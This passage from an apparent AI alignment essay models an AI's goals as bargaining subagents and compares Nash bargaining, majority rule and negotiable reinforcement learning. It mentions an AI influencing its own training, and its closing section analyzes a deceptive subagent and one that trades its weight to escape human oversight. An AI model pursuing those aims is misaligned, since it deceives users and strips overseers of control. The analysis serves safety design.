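Under Nash bargaining, two subagents with equal weights and a fallback of 0.4 each would split one unit evenly, getting 0.5 each. Suppose the first then finds a way to secure 0.8 on its own and leave the other with nothing. It now gets 0.9 from the bargain and the other gets 0.1, although neither weight has changed. If the first could secure the whole unit, it would have no reason to bargain.

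According to Ngo, an AI might influence its own training by selecting or creating the data, by choosing what to explore or how to think so as to affect the updates, or by persuading people to change the training. A subagent with more access to any of these methods has a better fallback if bargaining fails. But as Ngo acknowledges, today's training methods may change a network without its consent, in which case its subagents have nothing to bargain over.

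A bargain between whole ideologies also doesn't guarantee protection for each goal within them. Lee and colleagues prove that a subagent made up of smaller subagents can gain from joining a composite while one of those smaller subagents loses.

### Learning and growth

As an agent learns, it may abandon the concepts it used to express a goal. Ngo's example is a medieval believer whose main goal is to get their soul into heaven, but who later concludes that souls don't exist. They could drop the goal, replace it with something similar, such as avoiding torture while alive, or keep acting out increasingly complicated hypotheticals in which heaven exists.

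Ngo's coalitional frame treats this as a negotiation. It has three assumptions:

- Goals act like subagents that pursue their own interests.
- The agent also has a higher-level goal of making its goals simpler and more systematic, which bargains with the others.
- Outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily goals can make binding agreements, but don't dictate what the agent does.

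If the goal of systematizing had unlimited bargaining power, the agent would end up pursuing one simple goal. Otherwise, its final goals depend heavily on those it started with. Ngo claims that even unsophisticated subagents might keep considerable influence because they secured it early, much as childhood goals still influence adults. Honouring these subagents' goals also becomes easier as the agent gains resources. A reader compared this to the Persian and Roman empires, which were famously tolerant of local customs, but noted that the tolerance applied only to those who surrendered.

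The footnote is apt because influence still depends on the rule and the fallback. Suppose ten new subagents develop one after another, each taking 10% of everyone else's weight. An early subagent that began with 20% ends up with about 7%. If the fallback, or disagreement point, is zero, the Nash solution gives it at least that share of the utility it would get if it decided alone. Majority rule guarantees it no minimum, though it may sometimes have the deciding vote.

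Learning can also change how much weight a bargain gives each subagent. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows this for people who share a robot. Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. This bet is also the Nash solution if Alice and Bob have equal weights and get no cake without an agreement.

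A robot that waits to see the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't do as well for both. Critch and Russell prove that a robot serving people with different beliefs must adjust the weights as it learns for its plan to be Pareto optimal. It multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to what the robot observed. If Alice and Bob started with equal weights, Alice's is nine times Bob's after the robot sees a red cake. These changes compound, so if one subagent assigns 80% probability to each of ten events that happen and another assigns 60%, the first one's share of the total weight grows from 50% to about 95%.

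This approach is called negotiable reinforcement learning, after *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). It seems to conflict with Ngo's claim, since early subagents will usually predict less accurately than later ones. But the coefficients don't change when the parties share the same beliefs, so an early subagent can keep its influence by deferring to better predictors about facts and disagreeing only about goals. A harmful subagent gains as much influence from accurate predictions as a benign one does.

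Critch and Russell warn that the parties must still be willing to uphold the contract after the robot has settled their bets. If Alice and Bob bargained again after seeing the cake, they would split it, and each would expect only 20.

Majority rule has no comparable way to reward good predictions or early agreements. But it adapts well to changing membership if the composite uses Brandt's urn, in which a random voter draws two balls and relabels the one they like less to match the other. When voters change their minds, leave or are replaced, the urn starts moving towards a maximal lottery for the current group. Earlier rounds affect the process only through the present mixture of balls.

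In one simulation with a Condorcet winner, the urn held 50 balls and the process relabelled a ball at random in 2% of rounds. By round 177, it had consulted only 160 of the 900 voters, and from then on at least 45 balls carried the winner's label in all but three rounds. Cycles take far more computation, and Brandt used 5,000 balls and 500,000 rounds to illustrate one. The guarantee also holds only in the long run, so an agent could make poor choices for some time before the urn settled.

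This slowness can be useful near a tie, because each round changes at most one ball. Suppose two opposed subagents with weights of 49% and 51% swap weights. Ignoring the random relabelling, an urn of 5,000 balls would need about 550,000 rounds on average for the share of balls favouring the new majority to rise from 10% to 90%. If the weights soon swapped back, behaviour would hardly have changed. The sudden flip therefore comes from calculating the maximal lottery exactly, and a composite that only approximates it may be steadier. But the urn's earlier contents have no lasting effect, so an early subagent that loses its majority eventually loses its influence too.

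### Will the subagents merge into one?

All of this assumes that the subagents remain separate. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that competent ones would not. In its main example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

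John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni, so they sometimes end up with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, they can sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability. If they choose the probabilities so that anchovy stays as common as before, the only net effect is to replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni. They have a reason to keep signing such contracts until no gaps remain in their joint preferences, at which point a single utility function describes their choices.

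This is a good argument against permanent vetoes, but it applies less directly to Nash bargaining and maximal lotteries. The contract completes incomplete preferences, and these rules already compare every pair of lotteries. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* also disputes the argument for agents whose preferences are incomplete. It proposes a rule for choosing between whole plans that is meant to let an agent keep its incomplete preferences while avoiding sure losses and never passing up sure gains.

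The more general argument for merging is that subagents can agree on a complete plan and hand it to an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. *Why Not Subagents?* assumes that the subagents share beliefs, and suggests that they might otherwise use bets or insurance. Critch and Russell show how this could work with a robot that behaves like a single expected-utility maximizer that is unsure whose beliefs are right, and that serves each person only in the worlds that person believes in. So a merged agent can still shift its priorities as it learns.

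Ngo replies that real subagents can't plan for everything. A subagent that relies on rules of thumb may rightly expect a clever plan to fail without being able to explain why in the planner's terms, and a merger would probably lose such warnings. Ngo expects coalitions and ideal planners to behave alike only when planning is nearly perfect, well beyond the point where most people would call an AI superintelligent.

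One commenter thought a coalition might instead collapse by picking a leader at random. Ngo objected that this gives up good compromises, and compared it to democracies that become dictatorships and are then overtaken by countries that stay democratic. Another commenter doubted that democracies would keep this advantage once AI could do most human jobs.

The example of the paperclip and staple AIs, which seemed able to agree only to an irrational merger, comes from Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). More recently, Dai has worried that if expected-utility maximizers can merge easily, humans, and AIs that share human values, may feel pressure to become expected-utility maximizers, either to join the winning coalition or to defend themselves against it. They might do so before they understand what their utility function should be.

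Ngo thinks that how easily agents can merge depends more on having simple, legible goals than on maximizing expected utility. Companies can merge because shareholder value is close to an explicit goal. Royal marriages could unite countries because they reduced each country's messy interests to those of its rulers. But Ngo is also optimistic because few existing agents want simpler goals, so they have a common interest in limiting competition that favors them, and because the universe has enough resources for many bargains. Another commenter added that preserving complicated values may take few resources, since an AI could keep humans alive and later hand resources back to them.

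The pressure that Dai describes seems real, and the rule for combining subagents affects how well the composite agent resists it. A majority can simplify the agent as soon as its members gain from it. Under Nash bargaining, a subagent with complicated goals must also gain from the change, unless the outside threat has already ruined its fallback.

### When the minority value is harmful

Nash bargaining protects a minority value whether or not the value is good. If a subagent that wants to deceive users has 1% of the weight and nothing to offer the others, it gets its way in about one of every hundred opportunities, which is a lot of deception for a system that talks to millions of people. Under maximal lotteries, a lasting majority of honest subagents would prevent all of it.

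A 1% share can also be dangerous, because a harmful subagent can trade it for control of the situation it cares about most. Suppose the AI will face 100 situations. The harmful subagent values control over 99 of them at 1 each, and control over the last, a chance to escape human oversight, at 100. The rest of the agent values control over all the situations equally. If they bargain over each situation separately, the harmful subagent gets a 1% chance of control in each. If they bargain over all 100 together, the Nash solution gives it certain control of the critical situation and no control of the others. If the rest of the agent also valued the critical situation at 100, the harmful subagent could get at most about a 2% chance of controlling it.

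Strengthening a good subagent can also strengthen its opposite. Lee and colleagues study the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model towards one trait seems to make the opposite trait easier to bring out. Suppose training raises the weight of a benevolent persona but allows only a small change in overall behaviour. If the added weight alone would change behaviour by more than that, something else has to offset it. Lee and colleagues prove that if only one persona opposes the benevolent one, and the remaining personas don't lose weight, the opposing persona's weight must rise.

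As a remedy, they propose deliberately bringing out the harmful persona and then suppressing it. In their model, to a first approximation, this reduces bad outcomes more than reinforcing the good persona alone, given the same limit on how far behaviour may change. They present this as a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have found such personas inside a real network.

Majority rule is better than bargaining at silencing a harmful minority, but if the harmful subagent gains the majority, that subagent silences all the others. Bargaining would still leave the benign subagents some influence in that case. Ngo suggests that one of them might gain influence beyond its weight, because it could warn people about the other subagents. The choice between the rules depends partly on how confident developers are about which values have the majority. Even developers who are 99% confident that the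 majority is benign and will last might prefer bargaining if a harmful majority would be catastrophic and a small harmful share of influence would not. Neither rule is enough if a single harmful act could be catastrophic.

Developers can also remove the most harmful options before the subagents choose. A harmful subagent can bargain only over the remaining options, which may have no value to it. Safety then depends on the list of permitted options, so the AI must be neither able nor motivated to change that list.
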